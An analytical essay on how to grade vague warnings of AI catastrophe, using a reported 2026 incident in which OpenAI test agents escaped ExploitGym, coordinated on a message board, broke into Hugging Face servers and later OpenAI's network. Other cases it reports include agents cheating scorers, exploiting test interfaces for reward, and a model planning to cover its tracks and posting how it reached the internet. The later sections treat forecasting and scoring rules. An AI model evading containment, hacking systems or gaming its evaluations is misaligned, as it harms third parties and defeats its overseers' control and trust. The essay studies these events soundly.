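# Grading vague warnings of AI catastrophe after partial incidents

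## What is a vague warning, and what is a partial incident?

For decades, researchers, executives and writers have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control and killing a great many people. Many of these warnings are vague, meaning that they do not specify exactly what would happen, how bad it would be, what would cause it, by when, under what conditions, or how likely it is. This makes them hard to grade, which becomes a practical problem after a partial incident. A partial incident is a real event that matches a warning in some respects but falls short of it in others, such as scale, cause or harm. People who took the warning seriously tend to count the event in its favour, while people who did not tend to call it irrelevant. Judging fairly between these views draws on the theory of scoring forecasts, the psychology of hindsight,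 and the experience of people who write and judge forecasting questions.

One partial incident, from July 2026, has an unusually full public record. AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task of many steps on its own.) Some observers said the incident confirmed the old warnings, while others attributed it to careless engineering.

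### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof that it did so. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never planned to release.

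Many of the tasks had no solution. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken through the prescribed weakness, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found traces of other agents while doing so. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face. After the attack began, over 90 percent of the agents active on the board joined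 it.

The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, and they hoped that material on Hugging Face would show how it worked. Early accounts said they were stealing an answer key, but within hours of setting up the board they could already produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag as well. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents simply searching for solutions, though it agrees that reasoning about the scorer kept many of them going for days after they had the flag. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so fooling it could not have raised their scores.

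The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as out of bounds. One noted that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A few refused to take part, and one of them called the activity "clearly unethical".

OpenAI's technical account reports that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained passwords and keys for a range of internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and says the company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The agents also used an account on another company's service for storage and took over a customer's application on a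 cloud platform.

The agents then turned back towards OpenAI. Between July 13 and July 19, agents got into the company's internal research network and gained full administrator access to a cluster of its computers. A different unreleased model did part of this, using keys that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or on its products. It noticed the intrusion on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intruder it could not yet identify, and connected the two events the next day. OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

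### What tempers the story

Nobody disputes that safeguards were off during the test. When OpenAI later reran it with the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's system for checking models' written reasoning for signs of trouble was also not running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

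The incident hardly tests a warning that AI would defeat the best protection its makers could offer. It fits rather well with a warning that companies would run dangerous systems with the protection off and would be slow to notice.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to the independent evidence. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded whether the safeguards were adequate, how far the break-in extended, how well OpenAI responded, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. It also excluded whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most to anyone worried about catastrophe. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could redact non-public information. They could not question the main model involved. They also had far too much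 material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. That model is a sibling of the agents under investigation and was itself one of the models in the attack. They caught a number of errors in its work and expect that others remain. The broad outline still seems secure, because OpenAI's separate account agrees with it and Hugging Face's disclosure is consistent with both.

The agents never copied themselves off OpenAI's machines. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, the models' weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, stayed there throughout. OpenAI could therefore end the incident by shutting down the runs.

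### Opposite verdicts

In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, the essayist Tomas Pueyo (2026) takes the incident as confirmation of the fears of "doomers", a common, somewhat unfriendly name for people who expect AI to destroy humanity. They had long feared that an AI would escape its containment, run loose on the internet, become uncontrollable and finally neutralise or kill everyone. Pueyo calls the escape "exactly what doomers predicted" and infers that their remaining predictions have become more likely. He also gives reasons for calm. In his account, the agents killed nobody and destroyed nothing, and only a handful of companies have models this strong, which makes them easier to watch.

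Many people who knew the industry better said something similar. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it an "open secret" among AI developers that such an incident was coming, and added that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent one (Toner, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had for years urged governments to make sure AI companies had adequate controls, and that officials had often dismissed the predictions as hypothetical or alarmist.

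Three months later, the journalist Eoin Higgins came to the opposite conclusion in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026). He argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly, that the agents followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators who spoke of rogue AIs and machine societies were repeating the industry's advertising. He cites an analysis, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on September 11, that blamed the breach on human decisions rather than a rogue AI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told an interviewer that basic engineering practice "could have perfectly prevented this incident", and that talk of autonomy conveniently absolves the company. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, worries that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. Nguyen,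 Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, note that a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating, and worry that inquiries that dwell on the model's behaviour could end up giving OpenAI a legal defence.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, which the record helps to clarify. Higgins writes that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do", but both investigations contradict this. OpenAI had not enabled communication between these agents, although it had trained its models to work together in other settings and suspects that this behavior carried over from them. Higgins is right that the METR inquiry could not examine the safeguards. Pueyo supposed that the AI had succeeded in getting the test results it was after, while noting that nobody had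 confirmed this. Wijk and colleagues instead describe a search for clues about the scorer that found little of use.

Khlaaf's claim is harder to settle because it concerns a test that OpenAI did not run. OpenAI found its package server compromised on July 5, patched it, and restarted the evaluations on July 7, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet. This is the only relevant evidence, and it counts against the idea that any competent repair would have been enough. It is weak evidence against Khlaaf's claim, since Khlaaf could fairly answer that the mistake was to leave the agents a route to an internet-connected server at all.

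Most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. "Human decisions caused it" and "the AI was misaligned" (that is, pursued ends its makers did not intend) can both be true. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He lists the mitigating facts, including the disabled guardrails and the possibly botched test environment, and grants that in a sense the AI only did as it was told. He replies that misalignment was always going to work that way. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, people included, and it too is doing what it was told.

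Alexander's reply is a good one against anyone who thinks human error settles the matter. It gives less support to the claim that the warners were right, because that depends on what they had said. Pueyo and Higgins both quote little of this, and each grades a general impression of what the other camp believes. The only warning Pueyo quotes at any length is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip story, and the quoted passage doesn't mention an escape from a test or a break-in, or give a date. Higgins quotes alarmed reactions from after the event but no warnings from before it.

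The verdict also depends on how "rogue" is defined. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the incident as an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue". Alexander cites a stricter definition from the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who reserves the term for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Under that definition, the agents misbehaved but did not go rogue.

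### Other incidents of 2026

Hugging Face was not the only case. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents from its own evaluations in which agents got out of a test environment, and Meta reported one. The problem therefore can't be put down to one badly built test at one company. According to CultureAI, a security firm, neither company caught these incidents as they happened, and they were found through a retrospective review of 141,000 evaluation runs and a notice from a testing partner.

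Alexander also describes two episodes from Anthropic's testing of its Claude Mythos model. In one, the model came across a test's answer key on a misconfigured machine while researchers were using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The text included plans for the model to cover its tracks. In the other, the model gained access to the open internet and posted details of how it had done so on several obscure public websites.

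OpenAI's investigation found a smaller case unrelated to Hugging Face. An agent was assigned to recreate a software package. It exploited an unknown weakness in its testing interface to reach the original package, copied that into its answer, and received a high reward. Beforehand, it had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the July attack.

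So the pattern extends beyond one test and one company, which weakens the view that OpenAI's engineering explains everything. But the cases all come from testing and training, so they are weaker evidence of how the same models behave in ordinary use.

Each is a partial incident, and Pueyo's summary of the doomers' fears shows roughly how partial. In his sequence, an AI first cheats, hacks, gets onto the internet and leaves instructions for other AIs. Later it replicates itself across the internet, and finally it tries to neutralise humanity. The Hugging Face agents took all of the first steps and none of the later ones. Whether anyone predicted those first steps is a separate question from whether they make the last one more likely.

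### Warnings and forecasts

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, or how probable it is, and its purpose is to be accurate. A warning is a statement that something bad may happen, and its purpose is to get somebody to act. The two call for different standards, which a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose a precaution costs *C*, and would prevent a loss *L* that will otherwise occur with probability *p*. On average the precaution pays for itself when

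*p* × *L* > *C*, or in other words when *p* > *C* / *L*.

If a disaster would do a hundred times as much harm as the precaution against it, any probability above 1 percent justifies a warning. Suppose someone warns of fifty unrelated dangers, each with a true probability of 2 percent, and everybody ignores the warnings. On average, one of the fifty will happen. All fifty warnings were worth giving, but about forty-nine were wrong if they are read as forecasts that the danger would happen. If the person had said "2 percent" each time, the forecasts would have been about as good as possible. We therefore cannot judge how well this person did from the record alone, without knowing what each statement was for and what probability the person had in mind.

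Unlike a forecast of disaster, a warning does best when people heed it and the disaster doesn't happen. Pueyo can therefore say without contradiction that events have borne the doomers out and that his own estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone has probably gone down, because people finally seem to be reacting. OpenAI did halt some of its training, and members of Congress introduced new bills, although Alexander thinks it may be too early to credit the incident for those. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", meaning a limited incident that people take as a sign of worse to come.

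The same sentence is often both a forecast and a warning. For example, OpenAI's account includes the sentence "Many external models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities." Grammatically this is a forecast, but it works as a warning because it comes shortly before a call for more spending on safety and security. This overlap is hard to avoid, because a warning needs some claim about the future to give people a reason to act. But a speaker who wants action has little to gain from making that claim precise, since a date can pass and embarrass the speaker, and a figure like 5 percent may make doing nothing seem acceptable.

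The double use also lets both camps reinterpret a warning afterwards. A warner can call it a forecast that came true if something happens, or a prudent call for care if nothing does. A sceptic can call it a failed forecast in quiet years, then dismiss the same words as hype or advocacy after an incident. Sceptics make vague statements too. Higgins calls the reactions "hyperbolic" without saying what future event would show that they were not.

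Resolution criteria would make the OpenAI sentence precise. These are rules, written in advance, that set which event, source and date decide whether a forecast came true. For example, the criteria could name a group of ExploitGym tasks, require that a model with publicly downloadable weights solve as many of them as OpenAI's research model did, specify who must publish the result, and set a deadline of July 31, 2027. The sentence would then be close to a checkable claim, a prediction worded so that informed people who disagree about AI would still agree afterwards on whether it came true. The person, panel or AI model that applies the rules is the grader. In the dispute over Hugging Face, nobody had written rules beforehand, and Pueyo and Higgins each acted as grader for a question of their own choosing.

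## In what ways can a warning be too vague to check?

Pueyo and Higgins could each choose their own question because the warnings they had in mind left so much unspecified. A checkable claim has to specify the event, its severity, cause, date and probability, and the conditions under which the claim applies. "Advanced AI could soon cause a catastrophe," an invented example of a familiar kind of warning, specifies none of these, though most people would say they understand it.

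| What is open | Words at fault | Three readings |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "catastrophe" | mass death; collapse of services such as power and water; permanent loss of human control over AI |
| Severity | "catastrophe" | affects one city; one country; most of the world |
| Cause | "AI … cause" | AI acts against its makers' intentions; people use AI as a weapon; people rely on an AI system that fails |
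| Date | "soon" | within 2 years; 5 years; 20 years |
| Conditions | "advanced" | applies to today's AI; only once AI outperforms people at most work; only if such AI arrives without new safeguards |
| Probability | "could" | 2 percent; 20 percent; 50 percent |

A reading is one precise claim that a vague warning could reasonably be taken to make. With three options for each of six gaps, the sentence has 3⁶ = 729 readings. The first five gaps produce 3⁵ = 243 different things to look for, and the sixth can assign each of them one of three probabilities.

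The total depends on how many options one lists (two per gap would give 64), and it exaggerates the disagreement because many readings overlap. For example, a disaster within two years is also a disaster within twenty. But some readings differ greatly. One person may take the warning to mean a 2 percent chance that a disobedient AI kills most of humanity within twenty years, while another takes it to mean a 50 percent chance that criminals use AI to black out a city within two years. Two years without a disaster would be some evidence against the second claim and almost none against the first.

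A warning can leave out the cause of the catastrophe, and this omission divided people over Hugging Face. A sceptical statement can be just as vague. For example, "Fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown" doesn't specify which fears, over what period, or what probability would be about right.

A forecaster can also be good at predicting how something will happen but bad at predicting whether or when it will. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six AI models on 4,760 scientific advances, asking separately whether, how and when each would happen. GPT-5.4, the best of the six at the "how" questions, picked the right technical route from four options 79 percent of the time. It was right about whether an advance would happen 49 percent of the time, about as good as a coin toss, and its dates were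 on average nine and a half months too late. These results may not carry over to people forecasting disasters, but they are a reason not to give a warner who described the mechanism correctly automatic credit for the date or the probability.

### What people hear in words for probability

Probability is the most studied of the six gaps. The best-known case appears in *Words of Estimative Probability*, by the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent. In March 1951 an official US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. This was an informal poll about a single phrase,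 but the people who disagreed had worked on the sentence together.

Wark's later and larger survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 percent of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" easily met that standard, with 90 percent of analysts answering close to 75 percent, but "could" and "might" did not. The most common answer for "could" was 50 percent, and only 60 percent of analysts came within 10 points of it. Even that may overstate the agreement, because Wark recorded a range as its midpoint, so an answer of 10 to 90 percent counted as 50. Respondents also disagreed about the length of "next few years", with 19 percent choosing two to three years, 30 percent two to four, and 34 percent two to five.

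Warnings tend to use the words that failed. Kent listed "could" as a synonym for "possible", a word he wanted to reserve, without odds, for anything neither certain nor impossible. On that reading, almost no outcome would prove the invented sentence about AI wrong. In *How much better can we get*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gives a range of 2 to 56 percent for "it could happen".

One remedy is to publish definitions, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, did for its reports. "Very likely" means more than 90 percent, "likely" more than 66, "unlikely" less than 33 and "very unlikely" less than 10. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers pick up these meanings. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on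 an IPCC report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the words, a second could open the IPCC's table of definitions, and two more saw a numerical range next to each phrase.

Without numbers in the sentence, a quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 percent, more than three times the official ceiling. Having the table available helped only a little. Putting numbers in the sentence cut the share of best guesses outside the official range from 53 to 41 percent.

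The pattern holds well beyond Illinois, where the first experiment took place. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, used 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports almost 11,000 valid responses and says that people in every sample read the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC meant. If the same holds for AI, readers will tend to take "very unlikely" to mean a much larger risk than the speaker intended, and "very likely" to mean a smaller one.

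Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, extended the test to intelligence reports, with 924 participants and the official US scale. On average, participants' ranges overlapped with the official ranges by 32 percent when they saw only words and by 66 percent when they saw numbers in brackets after the phrase. A link to a table of definitions or a mouse-over pop-up made little difference. A warner who defines "catastrophe" or "likely" in an appendix should therefore not expect many readers to use the definition.

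Professionals in the same field also disagree about what words like "likely" mean, perhaps partly because of the stakes. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. The study suggests that some forecasters may regard even a 10 percent chance of setting off an avalanche as high. People who worry about AI may well use "likely" in the same way, while their critics take it to mean "more likely than not".

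A vague description of an event can also affect how readers interpret the probability attached to it. In a 2009 experiment, Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave "likely" a higher probability when it described a loosely defined event, "the most extreme hot nights", than when it described a 4-metre rise in sea level. This is only weak evidence because the two events also differed in other ways, but it led the researchers to advise authors to define the event before attaching a probability.

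### How much accuracy rounding destroys

Readers can misunderstand verbal probabilities, and sorting forecasts into a few broad categories may also discard some of what the forecaster knew. Some intelligence officials doubt that much is lost, because the difference between a 60 and a 70 percent chance may be only gut feeling. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions about world politics.

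They first scored the original forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a broader category and scored it again. Using two categories corresponds to phrases like "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Using three corresponds to low, medium and high confidence. The percentages below show how much worse the score became on the median question. "Superforecasters" are the top 2 percent of performers in each year of the tournament.

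| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 142% |
| 3 | 7% | 55% |
| 7, equal in width | 1.2% | 10% |
| 7, official US scale | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were so close to zero. If someone gives an event a 2 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 25 percent, the middle of the lower half of the scale, raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times worse.

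Expressing probabilities in seven well-defined verbal categories loses fairly little information, but using only two loses a lot. The invented warning is less informative than either, because "could" doesn't indicate whether the probability is above or below 50%.

Among forecasts below about 14 percent, rounding slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole but made the superforecasters' median score 32 percent worse. So a forecast of 3 percent from most people may be no more informative than "under 14 percent", although a skilled minority can make finer distinctions. This matters for warnings about rare disasters, because the case for a precaution can depend on such small differences.

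The test has limits that bear on AI. Forecasters made their predictions on average 76 days before the question closed, so the test offers no evidence about forecasts decades ahead. None of them expressed probabilities in words, and the method assumes that readers know exactly where each category begins and ends. The experiments on readers show that they often don't, so the loss in practice is probably larger. The tournament's organisers also wrote every question precisely enough for a judge to settle, so Friedman and colleagues measured only the loss from vague probabilities, not from vague events or dates.

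### Getting a checkable claim out of a theory

Many influential statements about AI risk were never forecasts in the first place. They are arguments about what intelligent machines would tend to do. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, offer a way of handling them, which starts by sorting predictions into four types:

- **Timelines and outcomes** give a date for a milestone, such as a machine passing a certain test by 2000.
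- **Scenarios** are conditional. For example, if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
- **Plans** claim that a particular method would succeed, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it.
- **Issues and metastatements** concern problems with approaches to AI, or the field as a whole. The claim that AIs in general will develop certain dangerous behaviours belongs here.

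A grader can expect different gaps in different types of warning. A timeline has a date but may leave the event unclear. A scenario applies only if its condition is met. A metastatement often has no date. "Advanced AI could soon cause a catastrophe" might be any type except a plan.

The next step is to find the part of the argument that observation could prove wrong. Armstrong and colleagues do this even for the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment meant to show that a computer could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything. The argument places no limit on what machines can do. But the intuitions behind it suggest that the AI researchers of 1980 were wrong to credit simple symbol-processing programs with understanding, and that their approach would fail. Armstrong and colleagues judge that this prediction came true.

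A checkable claim extracted from a vague warning may be one the warning's author would reject. Armstrong and colleagues accept this, but warn readers not to broaden arguments they dislike or narrow ones they favour. They look for the most reasonable version that could turn out false, and ask later whether it is true. The extracted claim usually rules out less than the original seemed to.

Armstrong and colleagues' assessment of Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on "AI drives" is their most relevant to catastrophe. Omohundro argued that an AI built for some harmless purpose, such as playing chess, would be driven to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, because all of these would help it win at chess. Armstrong and colleagues separate a weak claim, that an AI *could* end up with such drives, from a strong claim, that AIs very likely *would*. They consider the weak claim almost certainly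 true, but the strong claim needs further assumptions. Plenty of humans have no great wish for power or self-improvement, so anyone making the strong claim has to explain why AIs would differ. The strong claim also assumes that the drives would be strong enough for an AI to sacrifice everything else to them. They conclude that the paper is much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

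This is a fair verdict, but the weak claim is safe partly because a single AI that grabs resources would confirm it, while no number of well-behaved AIs could refute it. The strong claim could be proved false, which makes it far more informative, so a grader needs to know which claim a warner made. The same applies to sceptics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "the boundary may be near" for what computers could do, and later denied having called AI achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues judge Dreyfus by the original text, which they think strongly suggested a limit to progress.

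### Why people stay vague

Warnings are often vague because the speaker doesn't know enough to be precise. Kent thought that for some important dangers an honest analyst can say only that they are possible, but that even this might prompt readers to make contingency plans. The IPCC used words instead of numbers partly because some of its events were hard to define and its authors disagreed about the odds. Others fear that a number gives a guess too much authority. All these reasons apply to AI, where the most dangerous systems may not exist yet.

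A second honest reason for vagueness is that harm could come by several routes. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with a 3 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent. A warner who had to name one route would be wrong most of the time, even if the overall danger was real. But this justifies vagueness only about the cause. The warner could still say "by any route, more than a million deaths by 2035" and attach a probability.

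Another, less flattering reason is that a vague forecast is hard to get wrong. In *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) call the problem "vague verbiage" and favour tournaments that require numbers instead. Tetlock reports a range of 2 to 56 percent for "it could happen", so a speaker can claim to have meant 56 percent if the event occurs and 2 percent if it doesn't. Kent thought his own colleagues, knowingly or not, reached for an expression that seems to mean something definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility".

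The wording alone rarely shows why a warning is vague. It helps to know whether the speaker had a more precise view and left it out. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, as Friedman and colleagues recount, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30 percent. Their written advice to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote it later said they had expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

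## How is a forecast scored when the outcome is unclear?

If the Joint Chiefs had written "30 percent" instead of "a fair chance", anyone could have scored their advice. The Bay of Pigs invasion failed, so their Brier score would have been (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. An adviser who put the odds of success at 60 percent would have received a worse score of 0.36. Both calculations count the outcome as 0 because everyone agreed that the exiles had not toppled Castro. After a partial incident, people often can't agree on whether the event happened, so they can't agree on how to score even a precise probability.

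### Why stating one's true probability pays

A bad scoring system tempts forecasters to say things they don't believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a weather forecaster often found it easier to work out how each possible forecast would affect the score than to analyse the weather. Squaring the error removes the temptation. Suppose someone believes an event has probability *r* but states a probability *p*. The Brier score this person should expect is

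*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*² = (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The last term doesn't depend on what the person reports, and the squared term before it is zero only when *p* = *r*. Someone who believes the probability is 10 percent expects a score of 0.09 for reporting 10 percent, 0.10 for reporting zero and 0.13 for reporting 30 percent.

Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome matters because it makes honesty the best strategy. If the penalty were the plain distance, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.18 for an honest answer and 0.10 for saying zero. That would reward forecasters for rounding every small risk down to zero, an especially bad habit in people who assess disasters.

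Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, argue that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful as well as honest.

The logarithmic score, which Gneiting traces to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. A 10 percent forecast scores −ln 0.1 = 2.30 if the event happens and −ln 0.9 = 0.11 if it doesn't.

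The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for rare disasters. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1 percent chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, so the score hardly separates them. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8, and anyone who said zero gets an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score is useful if the aim is to punish complacency, but one mistaken "yes" from a grader can ruin a good forecaster's record. The Brier score is therefore safer when outcomes are in dispute.

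### Four ways to score a split verdict

In an invented example, a warner gives a 90 percent chance that an AI system will "escape human control" by the end of 2026, and a sceptic gives 10 percent. Ten graders then consider whether the Hugging Face break-in counts, and four decide that it does. The share of graders who say the event happened, *q*, is therefore 0.4. There are at least four ways to score the two forecasts.

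| Rule | Formula | Sceptic (10%) | Warner (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict no: only the full event counts | *p*² | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Strict yes: a partial match counts | (1 − *p*)² | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Fractional outcome: the event "40 percent happened" | (*p* − *q*)² | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Average over verdicts: score under yes and under no, then weight by votes | *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² | 0.33 | 0.49 |

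With the strict rules, the result depends on which one the panel adopts. If it goes by majority, the sceptic wins by 0.80, but if two graders change their votes, the warner wins by the same margin. The other two rules are less sensitive to changed votes. With one changed vote the sceptic and the warner tie, and with two the warner leads by 0.16.

The fractional and average rules look quite different, but they are nearly the same rule. The equation for honest forecasting holds just as well with *q* in place of *r*:

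*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The extra term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for every forecaster, so the choice of rule can't change who did better on a question, or by how much. But it can distort comparisons between people who answered different questions. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 on every settled question, but only 0.01 on this disputed one under the fractional rule. Under the average rule, nobody can score below 0.24 on it. Graders should therefore compare people only on questions they all answered.

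*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two stock defences that forecasters use when their predictions fail: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. The fractional rule gives some credit for "almost", though the graders decide how much. It also gives partial credit to sceptics who argue, when an event does occur, that it only just counted. It gives no credit for "eventually", and it shouldn't if the forecast had a date.

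### Predicting the graders

Someone who knows that a panel will decide the outcome has a reason to forecast the panel. Suppose a forecaster sees a 5 percent chance of a full escape that every grader would accept, a 60 percent chance of a partial incident that splits them four to six, and a 35 percent chance that nothing relevant happens. Under both the fractional and the average rule, the best forecast is the expected share of yes votes:

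0.05 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.29.

So the forecaster should say 29 percent while believing the disaster has a 5 percent chance. A newspaper that reported 29 percent as the risk of AI escaping human control would overstate the forecaster's estimate almost sixfold.

Majority voting doesn't solve the problem. The best forecast is 5 percent if the partial incident would win four votes in ten, but 65 percent if it would win six. The forecaster's opinion about AI is the same in both cases, and only the expected reading of the word "escape" differs. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a related problem on the forecasting website Metaculus, where the official result fairly often differs from the clear common-sense answer because of what most people would call a technicality.

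The scoring rules are still proper, but they reward an honest forecast of the verdict, which may differ from the event the warner had in mind. This difference shrinks as the claim becomes easier to check. When nearly all graders agree, the fractional and average rules both give almost the same score as the matching strict rule (strict yes or strict no).

### When the observation itself may be wrong

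Weather forecasters face a similar problem, because a tornado can pass unseen and a pilot can misreport ice on the wings. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* uses both examples and warns that ignoring such errors gives a misleading picture of a forecast's quality.

Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, explains that when observations contain errors, a proper scoring rule rewards good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, and can therefore give the worse forecaster a better score. Changes in the quality of observation over time can also hide real changes in a forecaster's skill. Observations of AI incidents contain such errors. Some of the 2026 break-outs came to light only when a company reviewed old test runs, so a grader working before that review would have recorded "no" for events that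 had already happened.

An invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose 5 percent of warned-of events really happen. A panel misses 10 percent of the real ones and wrongly says yes to 20 percent of the others. It will say yes in

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23.5 percent of cases,

and about four in five of those verdicts will be wrong. A forecaster who correctly says 5 percent every time gets an average Brier score of 0.214 against the panel's verdicts. One who says 23.5 percent gets 0.180 and looks better. Against the truth their scores would be 0.048 and 0.082. The false alarms do most of the damage because non-events are so much more common than events. A panel biased towards "no" would do the reverse and flatter sceptics.

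If the error rates are known, it is possible to undo the bias. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula. Let *m* be the chance that the grader misses a real event, *f* the chance of a false alarm, *S*₁ the score the forecast would get if the event happened, and *S*₀ the score if it didn't. The corrected score is

- [(1 − *f*)*S*₁ − *m* *S*₀] / (1 − *m* − *f*) when the grader says yes;
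- [(1 − *m*)*S*₀ − *f* *S*₁] / (1 − *m* − *f*) when the grader says no.

With the panel above (*m* = 0.1, *f* = 0.2), a 10 percent forecast scores 0.92 after a yes and −0.22 after a no. Neither is a possible Brier score for that forecast, but their average, weighted by how often the panel gives each answer, is correct. If the event happened, the panel says yes nine times in ten, so the average is 0.9 × 0.92 − 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.81, the same Brier score the forecast would get if the outcome were known. If the event didn't happen, the average is 0.01, which also matches.

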